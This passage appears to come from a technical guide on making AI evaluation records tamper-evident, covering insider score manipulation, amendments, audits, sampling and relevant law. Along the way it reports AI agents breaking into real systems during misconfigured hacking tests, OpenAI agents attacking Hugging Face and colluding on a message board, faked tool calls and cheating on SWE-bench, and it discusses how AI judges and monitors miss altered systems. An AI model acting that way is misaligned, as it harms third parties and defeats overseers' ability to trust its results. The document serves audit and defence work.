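A counter in ordinary memory is easy to roll back. The insider saves a copy of the machine's state just before P-417, runs the evaluation, dislikes the score and restores the copy. The counter returns to its old value, so the next attempt gets the same number. A TEE doesn't prevent this by itself, because it loses its memory when it stops, and the operator can replace anything it saved to the operator's disk with an older version.

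The counter must therefore be kept where the operator can't turn it back. It can be in a security chip, some of which contain counters that can only go up, or an outside log or witness can issue the numbers, and the program requests the next one before each run. The program must increase the counter before the model starts. Otherwise, an insider could interrupt the program after it produces a score but before the counter goes up.

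The insider can still use a second machine, which has its own counter. Restarting a TEE also creates a new signing key, under which a series starting at 1 looks normal. The auditor therefore needs a list of permitted machines, fixed before the evaluation, and a logged reason for every new key.

### Nonces from the auditor

The auditor can issue a nonce for each planned evaluation, as it would for an attestation, and reject any record that doesn't include that nonce. This stops the agency from submitting a lucky result from last month.

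This limits the number of records but not the number of runs. The insider can use P-417's nonce in ten runs and submit the best one. A short deadline helps a little. If grading takes one minute and the auditor requires the hash of the output within two, the insider can't do ten runs in a row, but could do them at once on ten machines. The nonce has to be combined with a program that accepts each nonce only once, even after a restart, which again requires a reliable counter.

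### Fixed seeds

An insider gains nothing by repeating a run if every run gives the same answer. A model picks its words using random numbers, which are determined by a seed. The program can compute this seed by hashing the auditor's nonce together with the proposal's identifier, so that the insider can't choose it. Repeated runs should then produce the same report.

In practice, repeated runs may not give the same result. Yagubyan set the temperature of two judge models to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness, and measured how often each departed from its own majority verdict when comparing two answers. The rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. On one question, half the verdicts still departed from the majority. Small rounding differences, which can depend on what else the provider's computers are processing, probably explain the remaining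 variation. An agency that runs its own model can reduce these differences by keeping to the same software and type of processor and by fixing the number of proposals it processes together.

The insider can also change the text of the prompt or proposal instead of the seed. When Yagubyan reworded the grading prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases. An extra space in the proposal could have a similar effect. The published plan must fix the exact prompt, and the agency must log the hash of the cleaned proposal before the auditor reveals the nonce. Otherwise, the insider could try different versions of the text with the known seed until one scored 7.1.

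### Comparing the log with outside counts

All of these measures depend on software or hardware at the agency, so an auditor should also look for a count that the agency can't edit. If the agency grades 1,000 proposals once each with a commercial model, the provider should have about 1,000 requests on file, so a total of 1,009 would be worth investigating.

A bill alone is rarely precise enough to show that runs were discarded or repeated. Nine extra requests add less than 1% to the cost, and automatic retries after timeouts could explain an increase that small. The auditor should ask the provider for a list of request identifiers and match each one to the records. Nine unmatched requests of the same length as P-417 are much stronger evidence than a slightly high invoice.

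An insider can keep extra runs off the list by opening a second account or going through a router, but those runs are of little use if every official record needs a request identifier from the agency's own account. A lucky result of 7.1 from the second account would have the wrong identifier, and the official run would still have only a 12% chance of passing. The extra runs do help if the insider can use them to find a favourable seed or prompt and then reuse it in the official run.

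Outside counts of runs are weakest when a developer safety-tests its own model on its own computers. No one bills the developer for those runs, and the usage figures come from the developer, which wants a good result.

### A sealed exam

The conflict of interest disappears if someone else runs the test. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose an exam for AI models in which the rules are public but the questions stay secret until the test. Its main steps are:

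1. The organisers publish the rules, including time limits, scoring and what they will release afterwards.
2. A small committee selects the questions, freezes them with the scoring code in an encrypted archive and publishes the archive's hash.
3. Developers submit their models before seeing any questions. They hand over the model itself or commit to a fixed version that the organisers reach over the internet.
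4. The organisers run every model with the same software.
5. They publish the results, then release the questions and the code.

The hash in the second step lets anyone check later that the committee didn't swap a question after seeing the answers. The rules also limit repeated runs. For example, they could allow one retry after a temporary technical fault, and either remove the randomness from the models' answers or set how many runs to do and how to combine them. If the organisers find a bug in the scoring, they disclose it, fix it and rerun every model, so nobody can use a bug as an excuse to rerun only a model that scored badly.

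In the safety test, the developer could no longer discard the run with 12 failures, because it would never control that run. A grant agency could use the freezing step by publishing the hashes of its model, prompt and rubric before applications open, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a particular proposal.

Cruz and Aji's proposal is a position paper, and they haven't tried it out. They acknowledge that developers can still test many variants privately and submit the best one, although developers can't select for luck on that particular exam without its questions. A developer that only provides access over the internet could also change the model during the test. The organisers could rerun the exam for a favourite and keep the better result, so they too need start records in a log that someone else runs.

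## Correcting, keeping and deleting records

A log that exposes every changed result will also expose many legitimate changes, because graders have bugs, test environments turn out to be misconfigured, and human panels disagree with AI scores. An evaluation system needs an approved way to make these changes so that auditors can tell them from fraud.

### Amending a score

In the safety test, the model failed 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%), and the limit is 2.0%. Suppose a reviewer reads the 12 answers and finds that three are refusals. The model repeated the dangerous request before declining it, and the grader mistook the repetition for help. The correct count is nine failures, or 1.8%. A cheating insider would aim for the same figure, so the evidence for the correction has to come from the record:

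1. The evaluator leaves the original records, their signatures and their log entries as they are.
2. The evaluator runs the repaired grader on all 500 saved answers.
3. For each wrong score, the reviewer writes an amendment that names the original record by its hash and gives the old value, the new value, the reason, the evidence and the author.
4. The author signs the amendment with a personal key.
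5. A second person reads the evidence and signs the same amendment.
6. The amendment goes into the log that holds the original.
7. A program recomputes the total from the original records and the amendments.
8. The evaluator publishes both figures: 12 of 500 as first graded, and nine of 500 after three corrections.

The second step guards against a bias that honest people can introduce. Suppose the grader also passed three harmful answers among the other 488. A reviewer who checks only the failures will find three errors and report 1.8%, although the model failed 12 prompts. If regrading everything is impractical, reviewers can check a random sample of passes mixed in with the failures, without knowing which are which. A person still has to read every answer whose grade changes, because AI graders sometimes grade the same borderline answer differently for no good reason.

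One of the three amendments might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
{
  "type": "amendment",
  "run": "ST-07",
  "item": "088",
  "amends": "c41f...09",
  "field": "score",
  "old": "fail",
  "new": "pass",
  "reason": "Grader counted a quoted request as harmful",
  "evidence": ["grader fix 5e20...7b", "regrade a9d3...14"],
  "author": "reviewer-2",
  "approver": "auditor-1"
}
```

The "amends" field ties the amendment to one exact version of a record. If the correction is wrong, a new amendment includes the hash of the first, and readers follow the chain to the latest amendment. If two amendments include the same predecessor's hash, they contradict each other, and an auditor has to find out why.

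An insider can change the three scores silently or submit false amendments. Both leave a different record from the genuine correction.

| | Genuine correction | Silent edit | False amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original "fail" | Still in the record | Gone, and the hash no longer matches the log | Still in the record |
| Saved answers | Refusals | Harmful text, unless the insider rewrote it too | Harmful text |
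| Regrading the original answers | The three items pass | The three items fail | The three items fail |
| Who is responsible | Two people signed | Nobody signed | Two people signed |
| Published result | 2.4% and 1.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% and 1.8% |

If both signers are dishonest, the procedure can't stop a false amendment, but they still have to sign a reason for it that anyone with access to the saved answers can check.

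The second signer should come from outside the team that wants the result, and ideally shouldn't know how close the total is to the limit. A small developer could ask its auditor to sign. Careless approval is as much of a risk as collusion. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors flagged faulty training environments and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. Whoever approves amendments also needs written criteria, such as a definition of what counts as a refusal.

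The plan published before the first run should state whether the original or the corrected figure counts against the limit. As with failed drug tests, the first result should stand unless someone finds a specific fault in it.

### Changing a published figure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how to correct a figure openly. In March 2026, 17 days after the first version, Anthropic added a changelog to the front of the document. A better check for cheating had found nine more unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, so the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that it marked the nine answers wrong without rerunning the test, and that it rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent set-up.

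A second score, for several agents working together, fell from 82.62% to 82.07% after the check flagged 11 answers and Anthropic reran those questions with the leaks blocked. Five answers were still correct.

Because the changelog gives both figures, outsiders can check the arithmetic. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the first drop is exactly nine questions. The second drop is seven, but the changelog accounts for only six. The one-question discrepancy is minor, but explaining it would require the item records.

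OpenAI's changes to its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra were much harder to follow. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first version of the web page, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again the next day. The maths score listed for a rival Anthropic model went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some changes favoured competitors, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health test. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance.

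That may well be true, since scores depend on the exact model version and test settings, which often change just before a launch. But Forlini had to reconstruct the changes from copies in an internet archive. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who wasn't surprised by the updates, told Forlini that companies should report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a figure. They could do this by publishing a signed amendment with each revised figure.

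Sometimes a published figure is wrong even though every item behind it is correct. METR estimates "time horizons", the length of task that an AI model can complete with a given probability. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that, until early March 2026, the software mistakenly used a penalised regression to fit the data. An error like this requires an amendment to the published figure, with the hashes of the old and new calculation scripts, but the items need no amendment.

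### When people overrule the AI

A grant panel may decide that the model undervalued proposal P-417 and raise its score from 6.4 to 7.1. The panel should leave the AI's 6.4 unchanged, because that is the score the model produced. As in Bicakci's design, the panel should record its own decision separately, and the members should sign their score and reasons together with the hash of the AI's record. An applicant who appeals then knows whose judgement to challenge.

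Separate records also let an auditor count the overrides. If a panel raised 20 of 1,000 scores and one university proposed 15 of those changes, someone should read the reasons given for them.

| What happened | What to add | Status of the original score |
|---|---|---|
| The grader had a bug | An amendment | Corrected |
| The panel disagreed | A decision record | Still valid as the AI's score |
| The input or test environment was wrong | A notice of invalidity and a new logged run | Invalid, but kept |

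### Environments that turn out to be misconfigured

In summer 2026, several AI companies discovered that some of their tests had not run under the conditions they assumed. Irregular, an Israeli security company, gave AI models hacking exercises with fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and some broke into real systems. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google among the companies that disclosed such incidents.

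These incidents harmed outsiders, and nobody has reported falsified scores in them, but they show what it takes to find every run that a hidden fault affected. Signatures alone would not have exposed the fault. A record that listed "no internet access" in its settings would still have passed the signature check, because nobody had altered the record.

Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a separate escape from a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection.

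The search covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, and it missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had access. Anthropic noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs such as public internet addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which an AI model then reviewed. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity.

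If every run's record had included a test of its network connection, Anthropic could have started with a list of the runs that were actually online. The 2026 cases suggest recording the following for each run:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Intended network access, and the result of a test at the start | Irregular's connection was open by mistake, while UK AISI had opened one on purpose in a separate test |
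| Version and hash of the test environment | Runs that shared a faulty set-up can be found together |
| Target names and addresses, and when someone last checked them | A fictional company's name matched a real website |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator, customer and any shared services | One faulty scenario affected several customers |
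| Full transcript and network log | Models reached real systems late in long runs |

The first row needs both values because a record containing only "internet: on" would not distinguish UK AISI's decision to allow internet access from Irregular's mistake. OpenAI (2026) explains that UK AISI deliberately gave models internet access so they could download tools, but didn't tell them exactly how they could use it.

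The target check has to be repeated because people keep registering new websites. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* recommends revalidating evaluations before each run, and the company plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions with its customers. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The signed record should include the result of that check.

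Evaluators should keep every transcript, because samples easily miss rare faults. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance (1 − 0.9^6) of including at least one of the six affected runs, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance.

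Customers of an outside evaluator depend on the evaluator's records. A commentary in SC Media recommends two contract terms. One would require the evaluator to notify a customer of any serious fault in an environment that the customer's runs used, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. The other would let the customer ask the evaluator to match all its past runs against the faulty configuration. Public statements are no substitute for these terms. For example, The Record noted that Irregular's account of its findings did not specify the total number of incidents.

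Early reports of no incidents also deserve some caution, because Anthropic's first scan missed one. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

Once the evaluator has a list of affected runs, it should log a notice that each one is invalid, describe the fault and rerun the test under the original plan. It may also need to amend its explanation of a fault. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After more analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Both accounts are dated, so readers can see what changed.

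### What the law requires

The most developed rules for correcting electronic records come from drug regulation. The US regulation 21 CFR Part 11, which the FDA issued in 1997, covers records that other FDA rules require and that a company keeps electronically. It doesn't apply to AI evaluations in general, but its requirements suit them well. According to eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, a company must:

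- use secure, computer-generated audit trails that record when someone creates, changes or deletes a record;
- keep the earlier information readable after a change;
- keep the audit trail at least as long as the record itself;
- be able to recognise invalid or altered records;
- hold people accountable, through written policies, for what they do under their electronic signatures.

The fourth requirement nearly amounts to tamper-evidence, but the regulation doesn't name a method. The audit trail could be a database table that an administrator might be able to edit. Part 11 requires extra measures, such as digital signatures, only in "open" systems, where the people responsible for the records don't control access. A grant agency that runs its own servers would have a "closed" system, so the stricter rules would not apply, although the main suspect there would be an insider.

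The FDA also enforces Part 11 selectively. A guide from the vendor IntuitionLabs lists the audit-trail clause among those that the FDA enforces at its discretion. In *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024), the agency confirms that it interprets Part 11 narrowly but warns that it can still act under the other rules that require the records.

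The same guidance lets companies discard an original after making a certified copy that preserves its content and history. Evaluators shouldn't do this with signed records, because converting a record to another format can break its signature. They should keep the original bytes, the public key and a description of the canonical form for as long as anyone might need to check the record.

In the EU, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and users of these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. AI that grades exams counts as high-risk, but the Act's list doesn't mention research grants. These requirements were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as exam grading, so an exam board should check which date applies. Developers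 of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including documenting adversarial tests and reporting serious incidents.

The Act also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their outputs. That requirement doesn't cover an operator who alters them, and the logging articles don't mention hashes or signatures.

Three US states regulate large developers of frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, requires annual independent audits from 2028.

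| Rule | Main duty | Tamper-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Audit trails that preserve earlier values | Altered records must be recognisable, by any method |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Not in the logging duties |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Documented tests and incident reports | Not in these duties |
| California and New York | Published frameworks and incident reports | Not in these duties |
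| Illinois | The above, plus annual audits | Not in these duties |

An evaluator can comply with most of these rules using logs that an administrator could rewrite. Falsifying results may still be illegal. California, for example, bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover an altered result from a test of such a risk. But the alteration would be hard to prove without tamper-evident records.

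### Erasing personal data

Some laws require deletion. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Exceptions apply, for instance, when another law requires the organisation to keep the data or when a legal claim depends on it. If no exception applies, the agency may have to erase P-417's record, which contains the applicant's plans and the model's assessment of them. But the agency can't remove entry 418 from an append-only log without breaking the log.

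The agency can avoid this conflict if it prepares for it before the evaluation:

1. It gives each record a random identifier, its own salt and its own encryption key.
2. It stores the encrypted record outside the log and puts only a salted hash in the log.
3. When a request arrives, two people confirm that it is genuine and that no appeal is pending.
4. The agency deletes the record, the salt and the key, including any backups.
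5. It logs a signed notice with the entry number, the date and the legal ground, but no personal data.

Once the agency deletes the salt, nobody can guess the score from the remaining hash. The signature must cover the salted hash, or the agency must delete the signature too. The hash of the proposal also needs a salt, or anyone who later obtains the proposal can match it to the log.

Destroying the key matters most for write-once storage, where the file can't be deleted but becomes unreadable without its key. The keys must therefore be stored somewhere that allows deletion. Each record also needs its own key, since destroying a shared one would make the other 999 records unreadable too. Whether a regulator will accept a destroyed key as erasure is a legal question that the agency should ask before it builds the system.

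Safety-test transcripts can contain personal data that nobody expected. In four of the runs at Irregular, Claude got into a real company's database, which held several hundred rows of production data. To remove such data but keep the rest of the transcript, an evaluator can divide the transcript into short pieces and give each one its own salted hash. The evaluator can then erase the pieces that contain personal data, and the rest can still be verified.

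After the erasure, the log still proves that entry 418 existed and that nobody has replaced its hash, and the inclusion proofs for the other 999 records still work. But the agency can no longer prove that P-417 scored 6.4, what reasons the model gave or whether the score justified the rejection. An auditor can recompute the average of only 999 scores. If an auditor checked and signed the full total before the erasure, later readers can rely on that signature, but they can't repeat the calculation. An applicant who kept the record, its salt and an inclusion proof can still prove the score. If the agency gave copies to anyone else, it should tell them to delete those copies.

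An insider could also use a fake erasure request to destroy evidence, for example after changing P-417's score to 7.1. Auditors should compare the number of erasure notices with the number of requests, and ask some of the supposed requesters whether they made one. They should start with erased records of proposals that are still on the list of successful ones, because an applicant who has just won a grant has little reason to want its record destroyed.

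## Auditing a set of records and explaining a failed check

An outside auditor who receives 1,000 evaluation records from a grant agency has to find out whether anyone changed, removed or replaced them. A computer can do most of the checks on every record within minutes. Rerunning the model takes longer, so the auditor does that only for a sample.

### What to collect before opening the records

If the agency supplies the records, the public key and the log's root, everything will match, because a dishonest agency would supply a matching set. The auditor should therefore get the following from other people first:

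| Item | Who can supply it | What the agency could do if it supplied the item |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted machines and signing keys | The public log, if the agency published the list before the evaluation | Sign altered records with a new key |
| Reference manifest | The regulator or other body that keeps it | Add the hash of doctored software |
| The log's roots, from the evaluation day and from today | Witnesses, the public log, applicants | Show a second version of the log |
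| Evaluation plan | The public log | Change the number of runs after the fact |
| List of model requests | The model provider | Leave out discarded runs |
| Some original proposals and receipts | The applicants | Swap a proposal and its hash |

The auditor should also hash the whole bundle on arrival and send the hash to the agency, so that neither side can later claim the bundle contained something else. The checking software shouldn't come from the agency either. The auditor can quickly test the software by changing one digit in a copy of a record and confirming that the copy fails the check.

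### The order of work

1. Check that the set is complete. Under a plan of one run per proposal, each of the 1,000 proposals should have one start record and one result, and the sequence numbers should have no gaps or duplicates.
2. Rebuild the canonical form of every record and verify its signature with the key from the list.
3. Check the log. An auditor who holds every record in the log can rebuild the whole Merkle tree and compare its root with the witnesses' copy. If the log also holds other people's records, the agency has to supply an inclusion proof for each of its own. A consistency proof then connects the old root to today's.
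4. Check the attestations, including the nonce, the measurement and the signing key. Note any processor with a known weakness, and find out who could physically reach it.
5. Extract every score again from the signed output, apply the logged amendments, and recompute the list of proposals at 7.0 or above.
6. Hash the applicants' own copies of their proposals and compare the results with the records.
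7. Recheck a sample against the provider's copies or fresh runs of the model.

The auditor checks completeness first because a deleted record can't fail any of the later checks. Completeness is hard to establish when the operator chooses which records to hand over. For example, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They had to request data from OpenAI because they couldn't take it directly from the company's systems. The first set they received was a selection of about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI ran a broader search and supplied 1,196, some of which they already had.

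Most of the transcripts were still missing a little of the agent's activity, often because its isolated environment had restarted, and some seemed to end early. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators reconstructed approximate ones. Some transcripts also contained the faked tool calls described earlier.

To measure how much their dataset was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from a separate record of the agents' message board and looked in the dataset for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity in that period. The dataset and the message record both came from OpenAI, so the test was better at finding accidental gaps than deliberate ones.

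The grant auditor can run the same test with a source that the agency doesn't control, such as the provider's list of requests. The auditor picks 100 requests at random and looks for the matching records. If 3% of the records were missing, the auditor would find all 100 less than 5% of the time.

### When a check fails

A failed check shows that something is wrong, but most failures have an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one.

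| Failed check | Innocent explanation | Guilty explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad signature | A database changed how it stores accented letters | Someone edited the record after signing | Compare it field by field with a copy from the applicant, the provider or write-once storage |
| Missing sequence number | The run crashed | Someone deleted a low score | Look for a start record and an error in the log, then ask the provider whether it returned a full answer |
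| Two log histories | The operator restored a backup after a failure | The operator showed different logs to different people | Find the first entry that differs, and check whether the lost records reappear unchanged |
| Wrong measurement | An approved update went live before the manifest listed it | Someone loaded doctored software | Rebuild the software from its source and read the code that changed |
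| Totals that don't add up | One calculation left out amendments or unscored items | Someone edited the total | Rerun the original script and list every item that the two calculations treat differently |

A measurement that doesn't match the expected value often has a harmless cause. In one test in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, researchers reworded a model's instructions without changing their meaning, and in another they installed a minor update to a software package. Both changes caused the hash comparison to fail, although the system's decision on each of the 120 tasks stayed the same.

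Two log histories, where the operator signed different roots for the same number of records, are much harder to excuse. Formatting can't cause this. Restoring a backup can, but an honest operator would normally notice the break and announce it. A backup also doesn't explain two versions that differ only in the value for P-417, with 6.4 in one and 7.1 in the other.

The pattern of failures also helps. Suppose that three signatures fail and that 150 of the 1,000 proposals have scores of 7.0 or more. If the failures were random, the chance that all three would be among those 150 is

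150/1000 × 149/999 × 148/998 = 0.003

or 0.3%. That is a strong reason to suspect someone, unless the three records have another feature in common, such as an applicant with an accented name.

The auditor should save the evidence and run the test that distinguishes between the possible explanations before asking the agency for its own. An administrator who hears that the signature on proposal P-417 fails could invent a database repair to explain it. It is safer to ask for all maintenance records from that month without naming a proposal. If no test identifies the cause, the auditor should report the failure as unexplained and name the funding decisions that depend on that record.

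### How many records to recheck

Suppose someone altered k of N records and the auditor rechecks n of them at random. The auditor misses the tampering only if every altered record is among the N − n that nobody rechecked. The chance of this is

P(miss) = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

Each fraction is the chance that one more altered record escapes, given that the previous ones did. With 10 altered records among 1,000 and a sample of 258, the result is

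742/1000 × 741/999 × … × 733/991 = 0.0498

so the auditor has a 95% chance of hitting at least one. With a sample of 257, the chance of missing them all would be just above 5%. For a single altered record the formula shrinks to (1000 − n)/1000, which reaches 5% only when n is 950.

| Altered records among 1,000 | Records to recheck for a 95% chance of hitting one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 3 | 631 |
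| 10 | 258 |
| 50 | 57 |

Random sampling therefore works well for finding widespread tampering but can easily miss an isolated change. In the safety test, altering three of the 500 results is enough to change the verdict, so the auditor would have to recheck 316 of them and might as well recheck all 500.

Raising a grant proposal's score helps an insider only if the proposal ends up at 7.0 or above. If 150 proposals did, rechecking all 150 covers every score that someone raised to meet the limit, and takes less work than checking a random sample of 258. The auditor can then check a smaller random sample of the other proposals for scores that someone lowered.

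The auditor should choose the random sample only after receiving the records, using a number nobody could have predicted, such as the next root of a public log. Otherwise, an insider could alter only records outside the sample.

These sample sizes assume that the auditor always recognises an altered record. That is realistic when the provider kept a copy of its answer, because the auditor can compare the two and see that one has a score of 6.4 and the other 7.1. Comparing the record with a fresh run is less reliable, because the scores can differ even if nobody altered the record.

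### Why fresh runs differ

In the earlier example, repeated scores for P-417 averaged 6.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A run with no tampering would score 7.1 or more about 8% of the time. Running the model a thousand times would give the auditor a very precise average, but a recorded 7.1 could still be genuine.

If an auditor reruns only the successful proposals, the new scores will be lower on average even if nobody cheated, because some of the proposals passed by luck. An auditor who doesn't expect this could accuse an honest agency.

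Some of the variation comes from the settings. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* reports that raising one model's temperature from 0 to 0.7, which made its choice of words more random, changed a third of its outputs. The evaluation record should therefore include the temperature as well as the random seed.

Rounding also causes differences. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100, then does the same with the second 0.4 and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A processor running a language model adds thousands of numbers at a time, and the order can depend on how many requests it is handling together. The effect is tiny, but if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the text that follows may then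 be different too.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab showed how to remove this cause. It put the same question to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. It then rewrote the software so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a separate test job. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running models, have since added similar modes.

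An agency that runs its own model can use such a mode, and the auditor can then reproduce its results on the same type of processor. Customers of a commercial model usually can't control how the provider groups requests.

When an exact rerun isn't possible, the auditor can check the recorded text instead. In Token-DiFR, a method from November 2025, a trusted copy of the model reads the recorded output one token at a time and, using the same random seed, works out which token it would have picked next. The copy always continues from the recorded text, so one rounding difference doesn't affect every token after it. In tests, the method reliably detected a model compressed to four bits per number within 300 tokens of output. For P-417, the auditor would look closely at the score in the report. If the copy strongly favours a 6 and the record has a 7, somebody probably changed the score.

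### Setting a tolerance

If the agency used a reproducible mode, the tolerance should be zero. When a score differs, the auditor should check that the processor type and software versions match the record before treating the difference as a failed check.

Otherwise, the auditor has to measure the normal variation before looking at the agency's scores:

1. Take 50 old or invented proposals and grade each one ten times with the approved model, rubric and settings.
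2. Calculate the difference between every two scores for the same proposal. This gives 2,250 differences.
3. Set the tolerance so that only 1% of the differences exceed it. Using the measured differences avoids assuming a bell curve, which would underestimate rare large gaps.
4. Put the tolerance in a log, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results.
5. Grade the sampled proposals again and count how many scores fall outside the tolerance.

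In a random sample of 258 honest records, two or three will exceed the tolerance by chance. Eight or more would do so in only about one audit in 200.

If the standard deviation is 0.5, however, the tolerance is about 1.8 points, and a change from 6.4 to 7.1 would almost always fall within it. Fresh runs can then reveal only crude tampering, so the auditor has to rely on signatures, the log and the provider's copies.

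### Reading the outputs for signs of tampering

For an auditor, asking experts or another AI model to pick out suspicious outputs is a weak check, and *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* is the best evidence of this. The researchers wrote 120 artificial tasks, such as answering a question from a text, choosing a tool or refusing to reveal a secret, and ran them on a normal system and six altered ones. Each altered system had a change to one part: the model, the instructions, the tool descriptions, the retrieved documents, a software package or the program that processes the model's text afterwards. With three pairs of models and three random seeds, this produced 7,560 outputs.

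| Check | Accepted from the normal system | Accepted from the altered systems, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Strict rules | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| AI judge, Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| AI judge, GPT-5-nano | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| Comparison of hashes | 100% | 0% |

The judges had to decide whether an answer was good, and an altered system often gives good answers, so these figures don't mean that the judges were fooled 94% of the time. The claim in the title is also based on only two AI judges, both small by today's standards.

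A second test is more convincing because the researchers specifically told GPT-5-nano to flag outputs that seemed to come from a system that departed from its stated policy. It flagged 54.0% of the outputs from the normal system and 52.6% of those from the system with altered instructions, so its flags did not help identify the altered system.

A better reader can't fully solve this problem. The paper proves that if an alteration shifts the outputs by an average of ε, a test on N outputs can be at most Nε more likely to raise an alarm for the altered system than for the normal one. For example, if a swapped model answers differently once in 10,000 prompts, ε is 0.0001. With 500 prompts, even the best possible test is at most five percentage points more likely to raise an alarm for the swapped model than for the original.

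The experiment tested altered systems, such as changed prompts, models and software packages, not edits to stored records. The closest case was the program that changed the text after the model wrote it. GPT-5-nano accepted 77.4% of those outputs, the lowest rate of the six. An insider who changes one digit in a score leaves much less for a reader to notice, unless the written reasons no longer match the score.

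Hash comparisons also miss changes to any component the manifest doesn't list. When the researchers hid an instruction in the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each message to the model, 77.5% of the outputs changed, but every listed hash still matched. The manifest should therefore include the template and the temperature.

### Using AI to search transcripts

Reading transcripts still helps auditors find problems that signature checks miss, such as a test that an AI agent could pass by cheating. This is slow when transcripts are long, so auditors increasingly use AI models for the first pass. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that there is still no standard method.

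*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, reviews transcripts for cheating. Several AI reviewers read each transcript alongside a list of known ways to cheat and the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10 and gives a reason and the relevant message numbers, so that a person can go straight to the evidence. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

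AI reviewers also miss a lot. *How good are slop-vestigators?* had AI agents repeat an investigation of OpenAI agents that had colluded through a message board on a wiki. The best models recovered up to 51% of the findings. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the incident came from a company's internal use of its agents, even when the researchers edited the data to point to Anthropic. An auditor should therefore use reviewers from more than one developer, and shouldn't treat a clean result as proof that nothing happened.

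### What shared transcripts revealed

Publishing transcripts lets many more people look for problems. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents fix bugs in real software. Some tasks included the project's version history, where an agent could find the official fix. The SWE-bench website's public code repository stores the logs of systems on its leaderboard. After someone discovered the loophole, outsiders could use these logs to assess how much it had affected the rankings, which they could not have done with the scores alone.

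CAISI also learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they ran SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, without internet access, whereas CAISI allowed it. The benchmark's documentation had no clear instruction on this.

An evaluator who needs to keep the questions secret can share transcripts for a representative part of the test, or at least publish the settings and the method of review.

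Shared transcripts are better evidence if their hashes were already in a log. Otherwise, an evaluator who knows that people will look for a loophole could remove the embarrassing transcripts before posting the rest.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

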